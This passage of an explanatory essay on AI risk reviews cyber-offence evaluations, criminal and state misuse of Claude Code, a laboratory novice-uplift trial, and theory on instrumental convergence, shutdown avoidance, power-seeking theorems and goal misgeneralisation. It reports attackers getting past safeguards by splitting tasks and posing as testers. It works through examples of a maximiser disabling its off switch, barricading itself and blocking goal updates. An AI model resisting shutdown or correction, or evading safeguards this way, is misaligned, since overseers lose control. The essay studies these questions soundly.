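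Irregular's figures for evasion, or avoiding detection, are a better reason for caution. Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, although Astra was better at everything else Irregular measured. Zero Energy had no security staff to hide from. There is good evidence that the newest models can break into a well-protected network, but very little that they could stay there unnoticed while competent people were looking.

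Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, notes a different argument from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of tests, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair argument about risk, but it is weak evidence of what the models can do, because their public versions have safeguards and few users want a catastrophe. The safeguards are still imperfect. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so more than one in twelve got past this layer of protection.

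### How far behind are the open models?

A company that controls access to its model can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests and ban users. It can do none of these once it publishes the weights, and anyone who has the weights can often train the model to stop refusing. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models catch up with closed ones to prepare.

This delay was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) on short hacking tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) on the ranges. A full-length attempt at a range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model.

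A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed within weeks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It was much further behind at turning known flaws into attacks that take full control of a program. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks, but it failed all 41, while the leading models completed about 20.

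GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an equally capable open-weight model would come out between January and April 2027. Haigh expects one at some point in 2027, but AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Attacks with very few people

Criminals were already using earlier models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and had threatened to publish it. Claude looked for vulnerable networks, helped to break into them and chose which files to take. It then analysed the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000.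 Anthropic thought an operation like this would otherwise have needed a team.

That November Anthropic described a larger campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had Claude Code attack them. It got around the model's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions in each attack. If the time people spent fell in line with their share of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks as before.

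Only a few of the 30 attacks succeeded. Claude's output sometimes included made-up login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check it. Both accounts come from the company that sells the model, and outsiders cannot easily verify them.

A more recent case is harder to interpret. In late November 2026 an AI-assisted attack disabled several online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and millions of people could not manage their benefits for days. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026), a Hungarian report, notes that the government had not named the attacker. Until it does, nobody can tell whether a small or a large group carried out the attack.

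### Computer attacks on the four tests

These attacks fail the ability test if the operator is a government or a large criminal group. Such groups were breaking into well-protected networks long before language models existed, and skilled people could have done every kind of damage seen in the ranges and the campaigns. But an untrained person with an unprotected copy of GPT-6.2 Astra and a foothold in a network could probably carry out attacks that he could never have carried out alone. This is an inference, because AISI tested the models without people and the extortionist's skill is uncertain.

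The scale test is easier to pass. An attack that costs $168 and runs overnight is far cheaper than hiring a team of specialists, and that price limits attackers much less than the supply of specialists did. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, which may cancel some of the added risk. But they have to install each repair on every machine, and the NCSC now wants organisations to do this within hours instead of days.

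The extortion case also passes the cooperation test, because the criminal needed far fewer accomplices. Unlike the attack on Hugging Face, all these attacks fail the orders test, because somebody wanted them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo is a well-known baseline for what people can do with biological weapons without AI. In the early 1990s it had tens of thousands of followers, its own laboratories, members with university degrees in science and, by most estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. It spent several years trying to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless. As far as anyone knows, the cult's biological attacks killed nobody. It did kill more than 20 people with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on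 the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Aum could rely on its members to cooperate, but it failed at the science despite its money. The United States and the Soviet Union both built biological weapons during the Cold War. An AI system that enabled a group like Aum to succeed would therefore pass the ability test for that group, but not for a government.

Instructions alone would probably not be enough. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that a virologist has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it next time, which nobody can learn from a textbook alone. A language model might help with that, because it can answer questions about the particular experiment.

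### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in a working laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

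The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks imitated the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a substitute. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was how many participants would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

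Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The uplift ratio was 0.79, slightly in favour of the group without AI. With only nine successes, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did slightly better on the finer measurements. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and those who succeeded did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished,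 so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and 73 per cent for a tripling. The trial could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect, though it is reasonable evidence against a huge one.

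Specialists had also expected AI to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. In an account published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

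### Why tests and laboratory results differ

The forecasters had reason to expect a large effect, because AI helps novices a great deal with computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared how well novices with language models and novices with only the internet did on written questions and programming problems. The table shows its results beside those of Hong and colleagues.

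| Task | With AI | Internet only | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on solving problems in virology experiments | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| Questions on human pathogens | 41.3% | 10.4% | 4.0 |
| All computer-based tasks together | about 17% | about 5% | about 3.4 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The computer-based study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. When AI helps, this ratio is always larger than the ratio of accuracy percentages.

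The participants may be part of the explanation. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to know what to ask and recognise a bad answer. On the virology questions, the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent by themselves, about twice as much as novices using models. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took. In terms of the synergy ratio, the novices reduced the models' performance.

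The models also made mistakes that matter more in a laboratory than in a test, because a single wrong answer can waste days. They often gave Active Site's participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the answers often looked plausible but were wrong.

Some of the work is physical and hard to put into words, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. In the AI group, 40 per cent never showed a model a picture of their work, although the models could have commented on one. Practice at using the models might help, but the participants who used them most were no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

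The trial may have understated the danger, since attackers could spend longer than eight weeks learning to use a model and could add specialised software to it. But Active Site also gave participants help that attackers couldn't count on. It provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA work and never asked anyone to combine the stages into a single project.

Other evidence is thinner. In December 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. The announcement gives no figures for this claim, and Active Site's results support it only weakly and only for growing cells. Hong and colleagues report that earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer, or lasted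 only a short time.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used Reflection's new model, Beam, and others used Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was small and had one extreme result, so it cannot establish that. It also had no comparison group working without AI, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

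### Novices, experts and the baseline

Biology fails the ability test on this evidence. Five beginners completed the core tasks using only the internet, so AI did not enable the others to do anything that beginners could not do without it. Biology does not clearly pass the scale test either, because the plausible range for AI's effect on the laboratory work includes zero. AI makes novices much better at the work they can do on a computer, but it has not yet measurably changed how many of them complete the laboratory work.

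These results apply to models from mid-2025, and four new leading models came out during the trial. METR's author wants a new trial every six months. Staffing is a bigger obstacle to this than the $1.9 million cost, since a team of four worked on this trial for over a year. In November 2026, Reflection was still in the early stages of its own laboratory trials with more capable models.

Trained people may gain more from AI than beginners do. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that someone with basic university training in biology can ask a model more precise questions and judge its answers better. METR's author considers trials with teams of experts essential, but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Aum's scientists were more like such a team than like Active Site's volunteers,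 so Active Site's trial cannot show whether a language model would have helped the cult.

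## Why might a maximiser do harm that nobody ordered?

Extortionists and cults intend the harm they do, with or without help from an AI system. The firm that owns the robot hunter wants only a quiet yard, but its machine may still destroy the neighbour's lawnmower. Some theorists think such harm is more than bad luck, because a machine maximising almost any score will often gain by resisting its owners and taking things they need. Much of their argument is simple arithmetic, and computer scientists have since proved a version of it for idealised agents. Philosophers have found gaps between what has been proved and the conclusion people usually draw.

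### Three objectives for one robot

The firm wants fewer robots in its yard, so its hunter scores a point for each robot it destroys. Suppose the town has 20 other robots, and a local factory builds five more a week. If the hunter wrecks the factory, it can score only 20 points. If it leaves the factory alone, it can score 280 in a year. The highest-scoring plan is to fill the town with robots by ordering extra ones, just as a rat-catcher paid by the tail can earn more by breeding rats.

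Suppose the firm instead scores the hunter on how few working robots are left at the end of the year. The factory and anybody who might rebuild it are now the main obstacles to a good score. Once the other robots are gone, the hunter is the only working robot left. It could improve its score by switching itself off, but only if few new robots would appear afterwards. If there is a one-in-ten chance that people would then build 20, switching off leaves two robots on average and staying on to stop them leaves one, so the hunter stays on. The result depends on whether the hunter counts itself, which its designers may never have considered.

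A machine scored on how many machines exist would build more of them. It would compete with people for steel, electricity and land, even without any hostility towards them. A bridge containing 5,000 tonnes of steel has enough for 100,000 machines of 50 kilograms each, and the score doesn't count the people who use the bridge.

None of these scores includes people, but each gives the machine a different reason to help or harm them. A machine scored on how many robots it destroys has a reason to help the people who build robots, because they supply more to destroy, while a machine scored on how few robots are left has a reason to stop them. A yard robot with a cutting arm could do very little to help or stop them.

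### Four points or ten

Suppose a guard plans to switch the original hunter off at midnight, by which time it will have destroyed four robots. If it ran until morning, it would destroy ten. Staying on would gain it six points, so a pure maximiser will give up anything less than six points to do it. It could spend the time it takes to destroy two robots barricading itself in a shed and still finish with eight. Hurting the guard doesn't count against a plan unless somebody has made it lower the score. Sheckley's watchbirds refused to be switched off because of a loose definition of murder, but the hunter would resist without such a definition or any fear of death, because staying on raises its score.

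Whether the hunter gains by resisting also depends on its chance of success. Suppose a failed attempt alarms the guard, who switches the hunter off early, with only one robot destroyed. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of robots destroyed is 10p + 1 × (1 − p), which exceeds the four expected without resistance only if p is above one third. A hunter too weak to have that chance would let the guard reach the switch, but we could not predict from its good behaviour what a stronger machine with the same objective would do.

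Designers can change the sum by changing the score. The table leaves out any cost of the resistance itself.

| Change to the score | Hunter lets the guard stop it | Hunter stays on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 |
| Only robots destroyed before midnight count | 4 | 4 |
| Seven points off for disabling the switch | 4 | 3 |
| The same deduction, with an 80 per cent chance that anyone notices | 4 | 4.4 |
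| A bonus equal to the points lost by stopping | 10 | 10 |

A deadline works because nothing the hunter does after midnight counts. But if the guard comes at ten o'clock, when the hunter has destroyed two robots, staying on until midnight is still worth two points. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a standard statement of the wider argument, likewise assumes a goal that extends some way into the future when it explains why an agent would protect itself.

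A penalty has to be larger than the gain from staying on, and the designers have to know that gain in advance. If ten more robots drive into the yard overnight, staying on is worth 16 points, so a deduction of seven is far too small. The penalty also has to cover every way of staying on. In Colonel Hamilton's imaginary example, the trainers penalised the drone for killing its operator but forgot to penalise it for destroying the communication tower.

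The bonus has a different weakness, because at best it makes the hunter indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that Nate Soares and others met this limit when they tried to adjust a robot's objective so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. An indifferent hunter has no reason to fight the guard, but also no reason to keep the switch working. If the bonus is slightly too large, the hunter gains by getting itself switched off.

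Capping the score at four robots helps a great deal, provided that the designers also penalise effort. Bostrom points out that an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking whether it had made 32. Similarly, if the hunter is 99 per cent sure of each of its four robots, its expected score is 3.96, and another look might raise that to 3.99. With nothing better to do and no penalty for checking, it would go on looking, and might collect more equipment to look with. Even a small penalty for running time would end this once the gain from another look fell below it.

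### From chess robots to almost any goal

The hunter's objective is violent, but a peaceful objective could also lead to harm. Omohundro (2008), an American computer scientist, argued that a robot that only plays chess will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions, because it can play no games while it is off. In a talk that year, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that such a robot would also break into other computers to copy itself, steal resources, and behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that copies offer the most protection when they are far apart, and that a chess robot could use money to buy books and hire tutors. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he complained that his nine-year-old nephew understood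 why the robot would resist being turned off, while very intelligent adults kept arguing against the idea.

Omohundro also argued that advanced systems would become maximisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will lose money travelling in circles. Economists have proved that an agent can avoid all such losses only by acting as if it maximised the expected value of some score. A system able to rewrite its own program would therefore have a reason to remove its inconsistencies. This seems to me the weakest part of his case, because avoiding every possible loss may not be worth the effort. Bostrom makes the same point about inconsistent beliefs, which cost an agent little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

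Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some intermediate steps, or instrumental goals, would help with so many final goals in so many situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The hunter has a reason to keep its present goals if the firm decides to stop counting delivery robots towards its score. The updated machine would destroy fewer robots, which is a worse result by the current score, so the current machine gains by blocking the update.

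Bostrom combines this with the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, people cannot rely on a very intelligent machine to share their values. An agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi could make use of unlimited computers and the materials to build them. In a footnote he adds that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". But he says gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or for one with equally powerful rivals.

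### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle mathematically whether people were projecting human ambition onto machines, as critics suspected. Their model has a finite number of states, actions available in each, and a probability for every move between states. A reward function assigns each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as the model allows. The model represents being switched off as a state the agent can never leave.

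Suppose the hunter is at a crossroads from which it can reach four places and stay in any of them for ever: the yard, the workshop, the road and "off". If it maximises its average reward over unlimited time, the journey doesn't affect the average, so it goes wherever the reward is highest. If each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, "off" is best for a quarter of objectives and staying on is best for the rest. With 1,000 such places instead of four, staying on would be best for 99.9 per cent of objectives.

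The proof does not require the four places to be equally likely. Four rewards, such as 9 for "off" and 5, 3 and 1 for the others, can be distributed among the four places in 24 ways. "Off" gets the 9 in six of them, and another place gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any starting rewards, the rearrangements that favour "off" never outnumber those that favour ending up elsewhere, as long as the agent can reach at least one other lasting state. This is what they mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

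The main theorem in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" compares groups of long-run outcomes. Optimal agents tend to end up in the larger of two groups if it contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some states would turn the smaller group into part of the larger. Neither group can share states with any outcome outside the two groups that could be best for some objective. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost on the left may end the game, while the other directions lead to thousands of lasting outcomes. Going left is then the wrong choice for most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's usual points.

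"Power" here means roughly the best result an agent could achieve from a given state, averaged over many objectives. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two random numbers. Power in this sense means having options, and an agent can gain it without leaving anyone else worse off.

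The theorem assumes a far-sighted agent. An agent that considers only the next moment's reward gains nothing from being able to reach more places later. Turner and colleagues also proved results for agents between these extremes, but these results require stricter symmetries that real environments may not have. They only conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents.

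### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what follows if we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia. He models Sia's desires by giving a random value to each way the world could turn out, with none likely to be better than another. In a single decision between two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them helps Sia survive or gain wealth.

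Gallow does find three weaker tendencies. Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its desires in many situations, and to make choices that allow more choices later. The last tendency matches what Turner and colleagues found. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, today's is the best only one time in five, so it will probably wait. But favouring more choices later can also lead Sia to risk its survival. Suppose it can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Random desires favour playing because it offers more possible choices later, despite the one-in-six chance of death each time.

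He also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people, but few try to become one because it takes time and they might fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, building better technology first would delay the milk. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further on one point, disputing that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

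These results seriously weaken the claim that an unknown mind would be dangerous by default. They are much less reassuring for the hunter's owner, because people chose its objective rather than picking one at random. Gallow himself calls it a fair concern that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. That is good news if the task is fetching milk, but a machine trained to maximise an open-ended count of destroyed robots would still get the six points for staying on.

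### How much power, and compared with what?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which may seek power without wiping out all their rivals.

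Thorstad imagines a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which would hardly give it a reason to overthrow them. The example is a strong reply to anyone who expects every imperfect machine to be ruthless. But a machine that maximises only the number of robots destroyed has nothing to weigh against destroying more, because its score includes nothing else. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether real machines will have one overriding objective or many that restrain each other.

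Thorstad also objects to the theorem by replacing "off" with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 97 lasting states and the rest of the world has three, the theorem implies that most objectives favour Dreamland. Defenders could accept this, but then adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. They could instead reply that a clever agent would see that all 97 states are much the same, but that would make the number of states a poor guide to what an agent will do.

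The objection succeeds against using the count as a forecast. It doesn't change the hunter's own calculation, because the hunter would score nothing in Dreamland, where no robots are destroyed. The theorem adds little once the objective is known. It is useful when nobody knows the objective, which is also when counting is hardest to justify.

Thorstad's last objection is that the number of rearranged rewards that favour harm does not show how likely harm is. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Neither training nor upbringing assigns values at random. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection,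 noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they added that it may be hard to find one that does not reward seeking power in bad ways.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges the use of the word "promotes" in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom's conclusion requires that gathering vast resources promotes almost any goal. The natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Sharadin shows that the obvious baselines give absurd results. If the baseline is doing nothing, for instance, then doing nothing cannot promote getting a job, even when it is the surest way to get one. He favours comparing one action with another, so the claim that resources promote a goal is incomplete until it names the alternative. Buying up steel may help the hunter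 more than standing still, but less than chasing the intruder in front of it.

A maximiser already makes these comparisons, since it ranks every action it could take. In the off-switch calculation it compares ten points with four, so Sharadin's objection does not apply to that case. The objection does mean that a defender of the wider thesis has to show that seizing resources would serve the machine's goal better than anything else it could do with its time. Whether it would depends on the machine's abilities and surroundings as well as on its goal.

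### When deferring scores higher

So far the hunter has known exactly what it was maximising. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that tries to maximise what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait, giving the person a chance to switch it off.

Suppose the hunter sees a machine at the gate. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is an intruder, in which case destroying it is worth 5 to the firm. Otherwise it is a delivery robot, and destroying it is worth −5. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the hunter waits, a guard who knows the difference will let it attack only an intruder, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. The hunter therefore gains 2 over acting at once by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational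 person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad.

The gain from waiting comes from what the guard's decision reveals about what is at the gate. If lightning struck the switch half the time, regardless of what was at the gate, waiting would be worth only 0.5. A hunter that treats the guard's decision as equally uninformative has a reason to protect itself from the guard as well as from lightning.

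Real guards make mistakes. If the guard decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 3 − 5e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 40 per cent. But if the hunter is certain that the machine is an intruder, acting is worth 5 and waiting for a guard who is wrong one time in ten is worth only 4.5, so the hunter gains by disabling the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the person first communicates a preference: when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Sometimes ignoring the person is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

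A robot that doubts everything is of little use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from uncertainty grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. If the hunter could learn what the firm wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The result still shows that a machine can maximise and accept correction. The difficulty is to build one whose objective really is what people want, and which keeps an accurate estimate of how little it knows about that.

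### One line of code

Some people think the operator is the real danger, and an experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory supports them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had two humanoid robots play a game based on guessing which cup hides a ball. One robot played a person who had to walk to one of two spots on the floor without knowing which would earn a reward. The other was the person's assistant and knew the right spot.

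About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either spot, or pointing to either spot. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action, and calculated how good the result would be for the person (call this h) and for itself (r). Its choice then depended on a single line of code:

- An ethical robot maximised h. When the person headed for the wrong spot, it waved and pointed to the right one.
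- A competitive robot maximised r. It went to the rewarded spot itself, whatever the person was doing.
- An aggressive robot maximised −h. When the person headed for the right spot, it pointed to the wrong one, and when she was already making a mistake it did nothing.

The rest of the program stayed the same. To help someone, the assistant had to predict what she would do and know what would be good for her. It could use the same knowledge to mislead her. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse, and called for laws and regulation. Like Boden and colleagues, they held people responsible for what robots do. In *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016), Winfield suggested that robots could check their ethical rules against a secure server before using them, although his paper with Vanderelst had warned that this was unlikely to stop a determined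 designer or hacker.

This was a small demonstration with hand-written code and no machine learning. The aggressive robot's harm was also ordered, because a programmer deliberately put in the minus sign. The experiment supports the claim that bad operators are dangerous, but it doesn't count against the claim that well-meaning operators can be dangerous too. If one line of code separates helping from harming, somebody could also get that line wrong by accident.

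### Optimal agents and real ones

Turner and colleagues proved their results for agents that already choose perfectly, in models with a finite number of states. They acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, even when their skill is superhuman, and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe the whole situation. They expected the main conclusions to carry over, but did not prove that they do.

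Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, which covers any decision-maker that people can redirect towards different goals by changing a setting, whether or not it chooses optimally. The Bristol robot, with its one adjustable line, is a simple example. The result still describes a tendency across many goals and cannot predict what a particular agent will do.

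Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar came closer to answering Thorstad's complaint about random values. They considered only goals compatible with an agent's training, rather than every possible goal, and argued that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* still cautions against drawing conclusions about trained systems from theorems about optimal ones, and extends that caution to these later results.

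This assumes the machine has a goal and chooses actions because they serve it. A trained hunter might work that way and compare the ten points with the four. Or it might have learned only to steer towards anything that looks like a robot. In that case, the guard could walk up and switch it off.

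## Do trained neural networks pursue goals in this way?

A machine can behave as if it had a goal without having one. The American writer Scott Alexander gave a well-known example in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). His robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. It rolls forward a fixed distance, sweeps the camera round and measures how blue the picture is. If the blue passes a threshold, the robot fires at the blue part and then rolls on. Anyone watching would say it was trying to rid the world of blue things.

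Alexander then imagines a room with a grey projector that casts the image of a blue object into the air. The robot fires uselessly at the image and ignores the projector. Next he covers the robot's camera with a colour-swapping lens, so that yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to stop him, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. Adding a separate module with human-level intelligence would not change this, because the module would understand the mistake but the program would keep firing. A machine that really minimised blue would have destroyed the projector and protected its camera. Alexander concludes that the robot only carries out a behaviour, and that the goal belonged to the people who built it.

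In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai described a robot that behaves in the same way but does have a goal. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, expects any blue cell it shoots to change colour, and prefers grids with less blue in them. This robot would also fire at the projected image, because its model of the world doesn't include projectors. A machine that acts foolishly may therefore have no goal, or it may have a goal and a poor model of the world.

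In 2021, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, supposed that the robot had learned its behaviour through rewards for blasting blue objects. Its designers would have been trying to build a blue-minimiser and would have built a bad one. "Blue" worked as a target in training but failed when projectors and lenses appeared. Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering.

Armstrong's remedy is a robot that revises its own goal. Suppose it is a surgical robot, and the blue is a dye that marks cancer cells. It might notice that some healthy cells are blue and some cancer cells aren't, and infer that its reward was only a rough stand-in for destroying cancer. It would then hold back in doubtful cases and ask its programmers what they meant. Later it would have to allow for their biases, and for its own growing ability to manipulate their answers. Armstrong accepts that ordinary training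 would not produce this, so designers would have to build it in. They would also have to decide when the robot should ask, since it would be useless if it asked about every cell and might remove the wrong ones if it seldom asked.

### The coin at the end of the level

The robot hunter's score goes to the training program, not to the network. Two networks that take the same actions throughout training earn the same score, so the training program cannot distinguish one that has learned the intended goal from one that has learned something that merely coincides with it. Engineers often stop calculating the score once training ends.

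*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth ten points, and nothing else scores. A program generated many different training levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network learned to reach the coin reliably, using only the pixels on the screen as input.

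The researchers then moved the coin to random places the player could reach. The network still dodged enemies skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It picked up the coin somewhat more often than a player who could not see the coin would have by accident, so the coin still had a little influence. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a machine keeps its skill in new surroundings but does not pursue the goal its designers intended.

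To find out what the network had learned instead, the researchers let the player pass through the wall at the end. The player reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time, which suggests that the network had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall. But the system also contained a critic, a component that estimates how many points are still to come, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. Whether a coin was present made no clear difference to those estimates. The two components had learned different things, and neither had learned to value the coin.

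When the coin is always at the right, running right and fetching the coin both earn ten points a level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels lowers the average score for running right by at most 0.2 points a level. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that this small change in training greatly improved the network's behaviour, and that moving the coin more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) tested something closer to Armstrong's idea. Its agent went on learning in the new levels without any information about its score, and the paper reports that the agent went for the coin.

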